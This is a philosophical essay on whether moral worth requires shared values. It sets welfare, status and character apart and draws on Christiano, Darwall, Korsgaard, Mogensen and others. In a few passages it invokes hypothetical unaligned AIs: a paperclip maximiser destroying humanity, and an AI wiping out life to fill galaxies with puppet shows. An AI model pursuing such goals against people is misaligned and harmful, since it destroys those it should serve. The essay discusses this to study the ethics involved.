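# Must a being share our values to have moral worth, or is it enough that we value its experiences?

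## What is being asked when we ask whether a being has moral worth?

People who speak of a being's moral worth usually mean, loosely, that it matters. It would be wrong to hurt a dog for fun, for example, but not to smash a brick. Moral philosophers have narrower terms for the parts of this idea, and they disagree about what gives a being its worth. Some say it is the capacity to feel, others say it is having goals or interests, and others say it is understanding right and wrong. Another proposal is that a being matters only if its values are in some way like ours.

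That proposal came up in an online discussion of artificial intelligence. On 25 May 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posted an essay called "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", in which he asked whether people might reasonably leave the future to an AI whose values were not theirs. A reader objected that he seemed to have mixed up whether an AI has roughly human values with whether somebody deliberately built it to have them. The reader thought it obvious that a being can have moral worth in our eyes without having values identical to ours. We can be glad of its pleasure although the things it enjoys would leave us cold, and glad of its love although we care less for the ones it loves. But do we value an agent whose goal is to suffer as much as it can? Do we value one "motivated purely by hatred"? The reader left both questions hanging and drew a general moral: "Our values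 are our values; they determine our perception of moral worth." (Whether they also determine the worth itself is another matter.)

Someone else agreed, but pointed out that Christiano uses "alignment" in a narrow sense, in which an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. If the AI goes to buy apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges, it is still aligned by Christiano's definition. In the broad sense, an aligned AI has values that we would endorse. The first reader accepted the correction and answered that we care whether the AI gets things right, so its moral worth would depend on "what the AI actually did".

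By then "moral worth" had changed its meaning. In the remark about pleasure and love, the reader was asking whether a being's experiences and attachments matter. The remark about what the AI did concerned the results of its conduct. The two can differ widely. For example, a baby's pleasure matters a good deal even though its conduct achieves almost nothing.

Christiano warned about a similar confusion in the essay. He distinguished an AI that can suffer in a way that matters morally from an AI whose preferences we would think it good to satisfy. He worried that compassionate people who argued for caring about AI welfare would, without noticing, also argue for welcoming whatever the AI decided to do. Bradley and Saad (2025) make the same distinction in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, where they describe two dangers in AI development: creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity,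 and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. A single system could present both dangers.

### What "moral worth" can mean

"Moral worth" has at least four meanings: a being's moral status, the value of its life, the goodness of its character, and the value of the world it would make.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, at least to some degree. A neighbour's dog has moral status if its pain is in itself a reason not to kick it, whatever follows for anyone else. If the only reason were that the neighbour would be upset, the dog would have no more status than the neighbour's car. A 2013 version of the entry added that others can wrong a being with moral status, since they owe it to the being itself not to act against its interests without justification. Someone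 who slashes a painting may wrong its owner, or everyone who would have liked to see it, but does not wrong the painting. A common explanation is that a painting has no interests, since nothing can go well or badly for it. Philosophers also call a being with moral status a "moral patient", and they typically use "moral standing" to mean the same as "moral status".

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* divides a theory of moral status into an account of what status means, a view on whether it comes in degrees, and a claim about which property or properties ground it. Somebody who holds that a being must share our values to have moral status disagrees about the ground with somebody who holds that the ability to feel is enough. They can both accept that a being with status is one towards which moral agents can have obligations, as the philosopher Mary Anne Warren put it in 1997.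 Some philosophers reserve "full moral status" for the highest level, which leaves them room to say that a being counts somewhat without shared values and would count for more if it had them.

The value of a being's life usually means its welfare, or well-being, which is how well the life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes this as what is ultimately good for a person. The word "ultimately" excludes things that are good only as a means. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives the stock example of money, which is worth having for what it brings. Welfare is different from moral status. A prisoner under torture has a wretched life but full moral status, and his wretchedness is such a serious matter partly because he has that status.

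Philosophers have long disagreed about what welfare consists in. Most sort the answers into three groups, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

- Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing ultimately good for anyone and pain the only thing ultimately bad. Friendship or a scientific discovery improves a life only through the way it makes someone feel.
- Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the one living it gets what she wants. What she wants need not be a feeling, so on a simple version of the theory a novelist who wants her books to last does better if they last, even if she never hears of it.
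- Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Other things, such as being the dupe of one's friends, are bad for her even if she never finds out and never minds.

*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes Parfit's division of theories of well-being into three families as the standard one, then argues for a broader classification. More fundamentally, G.E. Moore and T.M. Scanlon both challenged the notion of well-being itself. But the three families are still the quickest way to see why people who agree about all the facts of a life can disagree about how well it went.

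"The value of a life" might also mean that it is good, all things considered, that someone is living it. Welfarists, who hold that well-being is the only value, judge this by adding the welfare in the life itself to its effects on the welfare of others. Non-welfarists may say that a life went very well for the person who lived it, but that even their enjoyment of it added nothing good to the world.

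Goodness of character is different again. When people call a man worthless, his character is generally what they have in mind, and they seldom mean that it would be fine to use him for target practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the relation between a person's moral character and her well-being as an ethical question of its own, and it could hardly be a question if being good and faring well were the same thing. (Kant's "moral worth" is a separate notion, which he applied to actions: an action has it only if the agent does it from duty.)

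The last question is how good a world the being would bring about if it had its way. This hardly comes up for a dog, but it may be the most pressing thing to know about a dictator or an AI in charge of the planet. Christiano wrote that, from the perspective of the long-run future, it is mostly what we care about. The answer depends on more than the being's values, since a kind but incompetent ruler can make a dreadful world.

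### What "sharing our values" can mean

The other half of the question is no clearer. The easiest difference in values to notice, and the least interesting, is a difference of taste. A taste is a liking for particular things or activities that others are not obliged to share. People who like vanilla ice cream do not think that those who prefer chocolate are mistaken. If a being had to share our tastes to matter, most people would not matter to most other people, and the reader in 2018 immediately set this version aside.

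A more serious candidate is inclusive concern, which means caring that others enjoy, love or achieve what they care about, whatever one's own tastes. Carlsmith (2024) describes something close to this in *Being nicer than Clippy*, where "nice" values give the values of others some intrinsic weight. On this view, if aliens do not want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons might outweigh it. For Carlsmith, the extreme version is preference utilitarianism. Its perfect adherent would aim only to satisfy everyone's preferences, while most people's concern is patchier.

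When the 2018 reader says that we can value another's pleasure without sharing the taste behind it, the inclusive concern is ours, and the other being may have none. Parents dote on newborns, who take no interest in whether their parents get what they want, and a person can want a shark to be free of pain without supposing that the shark wants the same for them. The claim that we need inclusive concern in order to care about a being unlike us is therefore different from the claim that the being needs it in order to be worth caring about. Somebody could accept the first claim and think the second plainly false.

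Sharing our values might also mean having goals that we judge good. A being can have such goals without caring about anyone. Imagine a mathematician who wants only to understand prime numbers and is indifferent to every living person. Many of us would call that goal good, even if number theory bores us, though the mathematician has no inclusive concern. Conversely, a man who cares that his friends get what they want may take on bad goals, such as helping them commit a robbery.

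Last, a being might share our values only in that it has a moral sense, meaning some capacity to act with reference to right and wrong, even if it disagrees with us about which things are right. An inquisitor who burns heretics because he believes it is his duty has a moral sense, though most people now find his goals appalling. Infants do not have this capacity yet, and few people would attribute it to a hen.

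It is also unclear whose values count as "ours". Human values vary between cultures and within families, so if "our values" are what some group of people now want, many humans do not share them. More generously, "our values" could mean idealised preferences, which are what people would want if they were fully informed and had reflected carefully. That makes disagreement look less deep, but it also makes it harder to say what our values are.

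### Putting the two lists together

Each meaning of "worth" can combine with each meaning of "sharing", so the question is really sixteen questions, three of which have clear examples.

| | Same tastes | Same inclusive concern | Goals that we judge good | Any moral sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral status** | A dog with a bone: it counts, though we do not want the bone | | | |
| **Value of its life** | | A happy torturer: his life may go well for him, though he lacks the concern | | |
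| **Goodness of character** | | | | |
| **Value of the world it would make** | | | An unfeeling paperclip maximiser: it would fill the world with things that we think nearly worthless | |

A dog delights in a bone that would disgust its owner, but hardly anyone thinks this difference in taste makes it permissible to hurt the dog for fun. The dog also has a welfare, and the bone presumably does it some good. It makes little sense, though, to ask whether the dog has a good character or what the world would be like if it were in charge. A dog can therefore have as clear a claim as anything to moral worth based on its welfare, while barely being a candidate for worth based on its character or how it would run the world.

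A happy torturer enjoys his work and has no concern for his victims. He may share many of our tastes, and he may have a moral sense that he has learned to ignore. Few people would defend his character or want to live in the world he would make. But his moral status seems secure to most people, who would think it wrong to torture him for the amusement of bystanders. Theories of welfare disagree, however, about how good his life is for him. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* quotes a passage in which Jeremy Bentham holds that pleasure is in itself a good and that this is true of "every sort of pleasure". A hedonist who follows Bentham has to count the torturer's enjoyment as good for him. A simple desire theorist will probably agree, since he is getting what he wants. An objective list theorist can reply that cruelty makes a person's life go worse, however much he enjoys it.

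The paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. *Squiggle Maximizer*, an entry formerly titled "Paperclip maximizer", presents it as the standard illustration of how an AI could destroy humanity even if its makers were competent and nobody involved bore any malice. We can also stipulate that it feels nothing. We do not judge its goal good, and few people would choose a universe of paperclips. It is not a sadist, though, and we may hesitate to call its character bad because it is unclear whether it has a character at all. A hedonist would say it has no welfare. The case is harder for a desire theorist, because if the machine's goal amounts to a desire, its existence may be going extremely well.

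Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, calls the paperclip maximiser the most common stereotype of an unaligned AI. He believes this image is a major reason why many effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) expect a future run by unaligned AIs to have very little utilitarian value. But a machine with the goal of making paperclips could still have feelings. If it enjoyed each new paperclip, its goal would be just as pointless, but anyone who grounds moral status in the capacity to feel would have to say that the machine has moral status and that its enjoyment has some value. They would still have every reason to restrict its access to steel.

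The agents in the 2018 comment are harder to classify because the reader described only their aims and motives. Asking whether we "value" an agent moved only by hatred could mean asking whether we would wrong it by hurting it, whether its life is any good for it, whether we admire it, or whether we would want it to get its way. Someone might refuse to trust such an agent with the care of animals and still think it wrong to kick it.

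## Can we value another's pleasure or love without sharing its tastes?

As the reader in 2018 assumed, people are often glad when others enjoy things they don't enjoy themselves. A grandmother who can't stand football can be sincerely delighted when her grandson's team wins, without coming to like the game.

She can do it because he is delighted about the result, while she is delighted that he is happy. A taste is for a thing or an activity, such as ice cream, whereas inclusive concern is for another being's enjoyment, and the ice cream matters only because it produces that enjoyment. Two people can therefore disagree about every flavour and still each want the other to get one they like.

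In 2023, Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, used ice cream to explain how we can value another's pleasure without sharing its tastes. He prefers vanilla to chocolate, and he called desires of that sort selfish. He also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and would like alien minds to feel alien satisfaction when they get what they want. He thought that when he said an AI should care about what we care about, people took him to mean that it should like vanilla. He meant that it should share his wish for others to enjoy what they like.

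Soares thought that the wider wish, however impartial it sounds, is still one of our values, and that nothing compels other minds to adopt it. In his parable, human travellers meet a horde of ants whose queen has feelings but would gladly kill the humans for their resources. The travellers assume that any creature with feelings must care about the feelings of others, but the queen's drones tell them that such concern is peculiar to humans. The travellers can still wish the queen well, but this will not lead her to return the sentiment.

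### Ann, Ben and the concert

Some numbers help to separate the taste from the concern. Suppose that Ann judges what happens by adding her own enjoyment to some fraction of Ben's welfare:

Ann's valuation = Ann's enjoyment + *w* × Ben's welfare

The weight *w* stands for how much Ann cares about Ben. At a weight of 1, a unit of his welfare counts as much to her as a unit of her own enjoyment, and at 0 it doesn't count at all. Ben would love a concert (+10), while Ann would mildly dislike it (−2). An evening at home is worth 0 to each of them. For simplicity, suppose the concert affects Ben's welfare only through his enjoyment.

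If the weight is 0.5 and Ben goes without Ann, she values this at 0 + 0.5 × 10 = +5. The first term is 0 because she is not there to hear the music she dislikes. If she goes too, the value is −2 + 5 = +3. She would therefore prefer him to go with somebody else, but if he refused to go without her, she would put up with the music, as she would at any weight above 0.2.

Now imagine that Ann shares Ben's taste, and would also get +10 from the concert.

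| | Ben goes, Ann stays at home | Both go |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann dislikes the music, weight 0.5** | +5 | +3 |
| **Ann loves the music, weight 0.5** | +5 | +15 |
| **Ann dislikes the music, weight 0** | 0 | −2 |
| **Ann loves the music, weight 0** | 0 | +10 |

Sharing Ben's taste makes Ann's own attendance worth 12 more to her, but it doesn't change the value she puts on his attendance, which depends only on the weight she gives his enjoyment. If that weight is zero, his enjoyment is worth nothing to her, even if she enjoys attending as much as he does.

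A shared taste can even put people in conflict. Suppose there is only one ticket. If Ann dislikes the music, she will give the ticket to Ben, since his going is worth +5 to her and her own going is worth −2. If she loves the music, she will keep it, since her own going is now worth +10. She would give it up only if she cared more about Ben's welfare than her own enjoyment.

This model is crude. It assumes that we can measure Ann's and Ben's enjoyment on one scale, which is doubtful, and nobody has an exact number for how much she cares about a friend. The total also measures only what Ann values, not how much good there is in the world. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, gives a reason to doubt that any such total could measure that. Ann benefits from her own happiness and Ben from his, but there is nobody who benefits from the total. Ann can accept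 this and still prefer some evenings to others.

The model also works for tastes much odder than Ben's. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their spare money on making paperclips and stack the boxes in their garages. He compares them with people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. A neighbour who reasoned as Ann does could be pleased for a man who had just finished his thousandth box, and think the box itself worth nothing. Carlsmith says much the same about aliens. Being nice to them does not mean adopting their preferences as our own, but it does include helping them on their own terms when this costs us little. (He gives weight to preferences as well as feelings, which raises problems of its own.)

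### What we want for someone when we care about them

When Ann sits through the concert for Ben's sake, she has a slightly worse evening than she would have had at home, but thinks it worthwhile. This would be paradoxical if whatever a person valued was automatically good for her. Stephen Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, argues that self-sacrifice would then be possible only through weakness of will, since nobody could end up worse off on balance by pursuing what she valued.

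Darwall, a moral philosopher, therefore defines a person's good without reference to what she herself values. Her good is, roughly, what it makes sense to want for her insofar as one cares about her. This explains what the word "welfare" means but leaves open whether the things worth wanting for someone are pleasures, satisfied desires or items on an objective list.

For Darwall, caring about someone involves wanting her life to go well for her own sake. A person could want another's life to go well without caring about her, on a whim or through an accident of association, as misers come to want money for itself. Suppose Ann wanted Ben to thrive the way a collector wants a complete set of coins. If he became miserable, she would be disappointed but not sad for him.

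One of Darwall's examples shows that we can care about someone without sharing her outlook. A woman in a deep depression feels worthless. If we empathise with her, we imagine how things seem to her, including her worthlessness. If we sympathise, we feel as someone who cares about her would feel, and then she and her welfare seem important. We might stop trying to help her if we came to share her view of herself.

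Darwall thinks that something is good for a friend because we ought to want it for her. Many people will think he has this backwards, and that we want it for her because it is good for her. Darwall replies with the example of a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two friends who know all the facts might still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. Darwall cannot see what they would be disagreeing about, except whether to want the illusion for his sake. This seems right up to a point, but the friends could equally say that they disagree about what is good for him, and draw conclusions from that about what to want. The example does not settle which comes first, but it does show that caring about someone can involve judgements that others who care about him dispute, even when nobody's taste in novels is involved.

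Darwall also distinguishes care from respect. If a toddler refuses his broccoli, his refusal matters to a caring parent mainly as a sign that he would find eating it unpleasant. Once he has grown up, what he wants counts in its own right, and a parent who still considered only his good would be treating him like a child. Ann might care about Ben and think that an early night would do him more good than the concert, but respect would still be a reason to let him go.

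In *Fellow Creatures*, a lecture on Kant and animals, Korsgaard (2004) asks what it is for something to be good for a creature, and compares a car, a plant and an animal. Rust is bad for a car, but cars exist to serve us, so the needs it affects are really ours. A plant maintains itself, so what damages it affects needs of its own. An animal also experiences what is good or bad for it, and it pursues the good and avoids the bad. Korsgaard says that such a creature "matters to itself", and that what is good for it is good from its own point of view. On her view, it need not like every means to its good. Dogs don't enjoy the vet, but they can appreciate feeling better afterwards.

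This does not yet show that a dog's good should matter to us. To show that, Korsgaard starts from Kant's idea that a person is an "end in itself", someone we must never treat merely as a tool. Kant thought that only rational beings have this standing. Korsgaard replies that when we treat our own good as worth pursuing, we value more than our rationality, because we also object to pain and injury as animals. She supports this with a test that Allan Gibbard suggested to her, modelled on an argument of R. M. Hare's. If you were about to lose your reason for good, but could decide now whether someone would torture you afterwards, could you honestly say that the torture wouldn't matter? If not, you already value the good of a creature that matters to itself, whether or not it can reason, so you can't consistently ignore the good of other animals.

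Korsgaard later wrote a book with the same title. *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021) quotes a passage from it in which she explains that to call something good absolutely is to say that it is good from everyone's point of view, so that we can all pursue it together. She does not mean that it has some free-floating goodness. In this sense, Ben's evening out can be good from Ann's point of view as well as his, even if she finds no merit in the music.

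Korsgaard (2022) argues in *Précis of fellow creatures* that everything good must be good for someone, and that what is good for a creature depends on its nature. Art and science are not good for animals that cannot appreciate them, so those animals' lives are no worse without them. She also argues that there is no neutral standpoint from which we could rank the creatures themselves and conclude that what is good for one simply matters more. If she is right, a creature's unusual tastes change what we should wish for it, but they are no reason to care less about whether it gets those things.

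It is less clear how far we have to take up one another's projects. In 1993 Korsgaard discussed Thomas Nagel's example of a man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro. Nagel thought this desire could give the man a good reason to climb without giving anyone else a reason to help him. Korsgaard's Kantian view is more demanding. In her 2004 lecture, she says that respect for other people requires us to regard the ends they choose as good and worth pursuing, and to help with them, other things being equal, when they need us. But even this doesn't require us to share their tastes. A friend might lend the climber her boots and be thrilled that he reached the top, without seeing why anyone would want to go up there.

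### Does it matter whom someone loves?

I can be glad that you love your child even though I don't love him and may find him tiresome. This looks just like the case of the concert, although love differs from a taste in a way that might matter.

Aaron Smuts, in *Is It Better to Love Better Things?* (2014), uses a joke to distinguish love from strong liking. It isn't funny to say that a woman loved her cat more than anything before she had her first child, but it is funny when a man says that he loved fried chicken more than anything before he met his wife. The man likes chicken very much, but he cares about his wife for her own sake. Since nobody cares about fried chicken for its own sake, Smuts treats this selfless concern as the core of love, though he accepts that lovers usually also want company and want to be loved back.

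When I value your love for your child, I value your care for another person as well as a feeling you enjoy. Would that love be worth less if the child deserved it less?

Smuts asks whether it is better to love better people, and is sympathetic to the "no-reasons" view, on which nothing about a person can justify loving them. If your wife's good qualities justified your love, you should apparently leave her when you met someone with more of them, which is absurd. Love is also unlike fear or anger. Fear involves judging that something we care about is in danger, and anger involves judging that someone has done wrong, so either can be mistaken. Smuts can find no comparable judgement in love. Saying that love involves judging someone lovable is uninformative until we can explain what makes a person lovable.

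Smuts also considers the suggestion that it is better to love better people because this makes the lover's own life happier or more meaningful. He replies that it may well do so, but that this cannot be anyone's reason for loving a particular person, because I cannot care about you for your own sake in order to improve my life. At most, the benefits are a reason to be open to love in general.

Smuts discusses the difficult case of Evita, who falls in love with an odd German in Argentina in 1950. The man turns out to be Adolf Hitler. Her love certainly seems inappropriate, and if it is, there seem to be reasons against loving some people after all. Smuts answers that the problem is Evita's lack of revulsion. Anyone who took Hitler's crimes seriously would find him repulsive, and revulsion usually prevents love. If she were properly revolted and loved him anyway, Smuts thinks we could say little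 more than that she was very abnormal.

Much of this is persuasive, but Smuts mainly asks whether love can be justified, while an onlooker may want to know whether it is good that the love exists. These questions can have different answers. Smuts himself says that a defender of the no-reasons view can accept that loving better people is better for the lover, or more meaningful.

Darwall, writing about welfare more than a decade earlier, gives the best reason for thinking that the object of a pleasure or love matters. He holds that the deepest benefits in life come from activities in which we appreciate things that really have worth. His examples include listening to fine music and bringing up children, which many parents find so satisfying partly because they come to appreciate each child's worth. He wants his own children's lives to seem valuable to them and also to be valuable. Either alone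 would do them some good, he says, but both together would do far more.

Imagine a lonely man who loves a woman he knows only from her letters. He worries about her health and sends her money for an operation. In fact a swindler writes the letters, and the woman does not exist. The man's concern is as selfless as any, but anyone who cared about him would rather he felt the same love for a real woman. Smuts could say that the trouble lies in the deception, or in the lack of a real relationship, and that there is nothing wrong with the man's attitude. Even if that is right, the example suggests that how good a love is for the lover depends partly on its object.

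This need not mean that parents of gifted children have the more valuable love. Smuts raises a similar objection to Susan Wolf, another philosopher of love, who thinks that the beloved's worth, the lover's affinity for them and the usefulness of the relationship all matter when we evaluate love. Smuts objects that a sporty father of two equally worthy children would then have reason to love the athletic one more. Darwall's point avoids this result if every child is worth caring about, athletic or not. But then it may not explain what is wrong in Evita's case. If people are worth caring about simply as people, then Hitler was too, and Smuts's appeal to revulsion seems the better explanation.

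If Darwall is right, I can value your love for your child without loving him, but I will value it most fully if I agree that he is worth loving. You and I then have to share a judgement about value, but that is much less demanding than sharing your love. Similarly, Ann may dislike the music at the concert and still suspect that it is good. If she thinks it is rubbish, and agrees with Darwall, she might rate the good the concert does Ben at +7 instead of +10. At a weight of 0.5, she would still value his going at +3.5.

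### When concern has nothing to pass through

Ann credits Ben with +10 because she believes he enjoys concerts. Suppose she finds out that he goes compulsively and is miserable at every one. She still cares about him, but she no longer wants him to go. Because she cares about him, she can want him to pursue a taste she does not share, but only while she thinks he enjoys it.

Soares gave an extreme example. He said he would be delighted by a future full of strange minds having their own sort of fun, however hard it was for him to understand. But he also imagined an AI that destroys all life and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are intricate and no two are alike, but there is no audience, and the AI itself feels nothing. A person with all the inclusive concern in the world could find nobody there to be glad for. (Someone who thinks that preferences matter even without feelings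 may disagree.)

Love has a similar limit. A man who follows a woman home every night may say that he loves her. But if he only wants to possess her and does not care how she fares, he does not love her in Smuts's sense, so there is no love for us to value. We might still want him to be happy, though we would prefer that he stay away from her.

We can usually tell enjoyment from misery in humans and dogs, but it would be harder in a creature very unlike us. Suppose it had a state that made it seek more and more of something that never seemed to content it. It would be unclear whether this was enjoyment or only craving. Whether the creature feels anything, and whether the feeling is good to it, are facts about the creature, but we would be using our own idea of enjoyment to interpret them. Until we did, Ann would not know whether to put a plus or a minus in front of the number. Cruel pleasures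 are a different problem, because we can be quite sure that the creature is enjoying itself.

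## What must a being have to count morally: feelings, goals or a sense of right and wrong?

If Ann stopped caring about Ben, his evening at the concert would be worth nothing to her, but most of us think it would still be wrong for her to break his arm for fun. Something about Ben presumably explains this, whether it is his feelings, his goals or his grasp of right and wrong.

A being could have feelings or goals without sharing our values. Of the three criteria, only a sense of right and wrong comes close to requiring shared values, but we can't judge whether it is necessary until we know how well feelings and goals account for moral worth without it.

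### Feelings

Anyone with a toothache knows that it is bad without needing a theory. Joshua Shepherd observes in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* that the value of such experiences seems to lie in what it is like to have them. Philosophers call an experience "valenced" if it feels good or bad to the one who has it, and many think that the capacity for valenced experience is both necessary and sufficient for moral status.

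Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, splits Peter Singer's 1993 view into two claims. The first is that a being matters for its own sake if and only if its life can go better or worse for it. The second is that its life can go better or worse for it if and only if it can have experiences like pleasure and pain. A mouse passes this test because it can feel pain, and so does a cruel man, whatever his moral values.

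Few people doubt that having feelings is enough to count morally, but it is harder to see why a being without feelings could not count too. In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies starts from the philosopher Peter Railton's idea that nothing can be good for someone who would be completely indifferent to it even when rational and aware of it. Smithies concludes that a being has a welfare only if it has desires, or similar attitudes, that give it reasons to act. Smithies also thinks that a desire gives its owner such reasons only by disposing the owner to feel pleased or displeased about something. On this view, a being that could never feel either would have no welfare, and Smithies assumes that a being without a welfare has no moral status.

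Smithies imagines the Blob, an alien that drifts on the ocean floor. It sees things and has thoughts, such as "That is red", but it doesn't care about anything, including its own survival. We can't do the Blob a favour by bringing it something red, or harm it by taking the thing away. If that is right, being conscious is not enough for moral status.

Most people will probably agree about the Blob, but they are less likely to agree about Vulcans, which the philosopher David Chalmers named after the species in Star Trek. Spock has muted feelings, but Chalmers's Vulcans never feel any pleasure, pain or emotion. They are still conscious, and they may do science, help their neighbours and bring up children. Chalmers asks whether it would be acceptable to kill one to save an hour on the way to work, and answers that it would be monstrous. But Vulcans would have no moral status if it required valenced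 experience, meaning experience that feels good or bad.

Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for your own convenience, even though a rainforest has no moral status and matters because of its effects on beings who can feel. But suppose the Vulcan is a hermit, and nobody with feelings will ever know or care that it existed. Killing it to save an hour would then harm nobody who can feel, but it still seems appalling.

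Smithies replies, more convincingly, that we are bad at imagining Vulcans and tend to picture a calm person instead. A motorcyclist fully anaesthetised after a crash might have no bodily sensations and still be pleased to be alive, but a real Vulcan could not be pleased even about that. David DeGrazia, who also ties moral status to feeling, imagines angels who do what is right but have no feelings. If they don't care at all whether they achieve their aims, he doubts that they have anything at stake. Shepherd is drawn to both DeGrazia's reaction and Chalmers's.

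### Goals without feelings

Perhaps the Vulcan matters because it has goals. Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, set out an argument that goals can be enough in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Anything we can benefit or harm deserves some moral concern. According to desire theories of welfare, we benefit a being by giving it what it wants. So if a being could want things without being conscious, it could also deserve moral concern.

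Mogensen does not accept the argument in this form because it would also apply to companies, and "we do not feel sympathy for Samsung." If wanting something is just being disposed to act in ways that you believe will bring it about, then companies want things too. Many philosophers who study group agency think they literally do.

Mogensen therefore follows Sumner and the philosopher Chris Heathwood in distinguishing two kinds of wanting. In 1990 George H. W. Bush said that he had accepted some of his opponents' demands to get the deficit down, although he hadn't wanted to. He must have wanted to in one sense, since he did it on purpose, but the prospect did not appeal to him. Mogensen thinks that getting what we want makes our lives go better only when the prospect appeals to us, and that this involves a positive emotion or something like one, which Samsung presumably lacks.

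Mogensen thinks emotions might occur without consciousness, so this may not bring us back to feelings. Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice, and then gave them a lemon-lime drink. The faces made no difference to how people said they felt, but they affected how much the thirsty ones poured and drank. Mogensen also imagines a driver who loses control of a car and is too busy steering to notice any fear. The driver sees only afterwards how deeply their fingernails have dug into the wheel.

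Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Mogensen, objected that these are examples of conscious beings who fail to notice an emotion, so it doesn't follow that something with no capacity for consciousness could have one. Mogensen conceded this, though he couldn't see why it should be impossible for such a thing to have emotions.

Shelly Kagan (2019) imagines robots on a distant planet who make art, form friendships and raise families but, according to our best science, have no experiences. You catch a small one and are about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs you to stop. Kagan has no doubt that it would be wrong to continue, and he thinks this is because the robots are agents, with preferences about their own lives that guide what they do.

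The philosopher Uriah Kriegel replies that Kagan's story implies the robots have feelings by using words like "desperately" and "angry". Kriegel thinks that rearranging a collection of metal plates does not harm it. Mogensen agrees with Kagan that dissecting the child would be wrong, but doubts that agency explains why. A company is also an agent in Kagan's sense, yet breaking one up does not horrify us. Mogensen thinks the story affects us because the child protests and the mother pleads. He concludes that agency combined with emotion may be enough for moral status even without consciousness, but he puts only modest weight on the story, since it is hard to imagine a desperate mother who feels nothing. This caution seems right, because readers who wince at the story may have forgotten that Kagan's robots feel nothing.

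Someone convinced by Vulcans that moral status doesn't require valenced experience might still think it requires consciousness of some kind. Shepherd asks what consciousness would then contribute. An experience of faint brightness with nothing else going on seems to be worth nothing, and it is not clear why adding more experiences like it would help. The best answer Shepherd can find is that consciousness puts Vulcans in direct contact with valuable things, but there are other forms of contact. A "zombie", in the philosophical sense, behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Shepherd thinks a zombie could still know that a painting is beautiful or that self-sacrifice is noble, and plan accordingly. If Vulcans matter because they can recognise what is worthwhile and pursue it, then zombies matter too.

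Smithies also thinks that hypothetical Vulcans and zombies either both have moral status or both lack it. Smithies argues that zombies have none, so Vulcans have none either, whereas Shepherd is very tempted to say that both have it. The choice between these views depends on whether you are more confident that killing the Vulcan would be wrong or that dismantling the zombie would be fine.

Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can also confer moral status, in a way that doesn't depend on welfare. Autonomy is, roughly, the ability to run your own life by reflecting on it. For example, a dieter who wants cake but would rather not want it can take sides among their own desires.

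Mogensen suggests that we might be able to wrong a being that nothing could harm, since we can evidently wrong people without harming them. Suppose a friend secretly hacks into your accounts and invests your savings so well that you end up richer. Most people would say your friend has wronged you. They would say the same of someone who slips undetectable bits of meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if the housemate avoids meat only for the animals' sake and would be no worse off for eating it.

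Qureshi wondered whether we have to respect choices only when the chooser has a welfare. The examples leave this possibility open because the vegan and the saver both have one. They show that some wrongs are not harms, but not that we can commit such wrongs against a being that cannot be harmed. Mogensen is inclined to think that autonomy requires consciousness, because our experiences seem to be what makes our beliefs about the world rational. If it does, the appeal to autonomy would better support the moral standing of Vulcans than that of Kagan's robots.

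On most of these views, a being can count morally however strange its goals are. But Mogensen notes that some philosophers think a truly autonomous being must value things that really are valuable. If they are right, a being whose only claim to moral status was its autonomy would lose that status if its values were bad enough. But this kind of autonomy doesn't seem to explain what we owe to people, since a vegan's claim to meatless stew doesn't depend on whether she is right about animals.

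### A sense of right and wrong

Immanuel Kant thought that people have dignity because they can govern themselves by reason. They can ask whether everyone could act on the principle they are considering, and act differently if the answer is no. He counted only such beings as ends in themselves, so he thought we have no direct duties to animals. In his view, a man should still not beat his dog, because cruelty to dogs makes people callous towards one another.

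In *The Elusive Nature of Human Dignity*, the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy (2007) explains why Kant's view appeals to people who distrust utilitarianism. A utilitarian has to work out the consequences of slavery before condemning it, whereas for Kant slavery is an affront to the dignity of each enslaved person. But Murphy also points out that Kant sometimes based this dignity on a freedom of the will that lies outside ordinary cause and effect, and it may be impossible to show that we have such freedom.

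For Kant, a being counts morally if it can recognise moral requirements and be moved by them, even if it usually ignores them. An inquisitor who burns heretics out of duty qualifies, and so does a poisoner who knows that poisoning is wrong. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that we may not deny all respect even to a vicious man, and he condemns punishments such as having someone torn apart by dogs.

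John Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that we owe equal justice to anyone who can form a conception of their own good and acquire, at least to some minimum degree, a sense of justice, which is a normally effective desire to act on fair principles. He includes infants, because this ability need not have developed yet. He does not quite say that a being must have the ability to be owed justice, but he doubts that we owe strict justice to creatures without it. He still thinks cruelty to animals is wrong, because their capacity for pleasure and pain gives us duties of compassion and humanity.

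Rawls asks for a little more than Kant seems to. In his view, someone who can see that a rule is fair but could never come to want to follow it lacks a sense of justice. But two people can both have a sense of justice and agree about very little else. A monk and a casino owner might share no goals and still be able to treat each other fairly.

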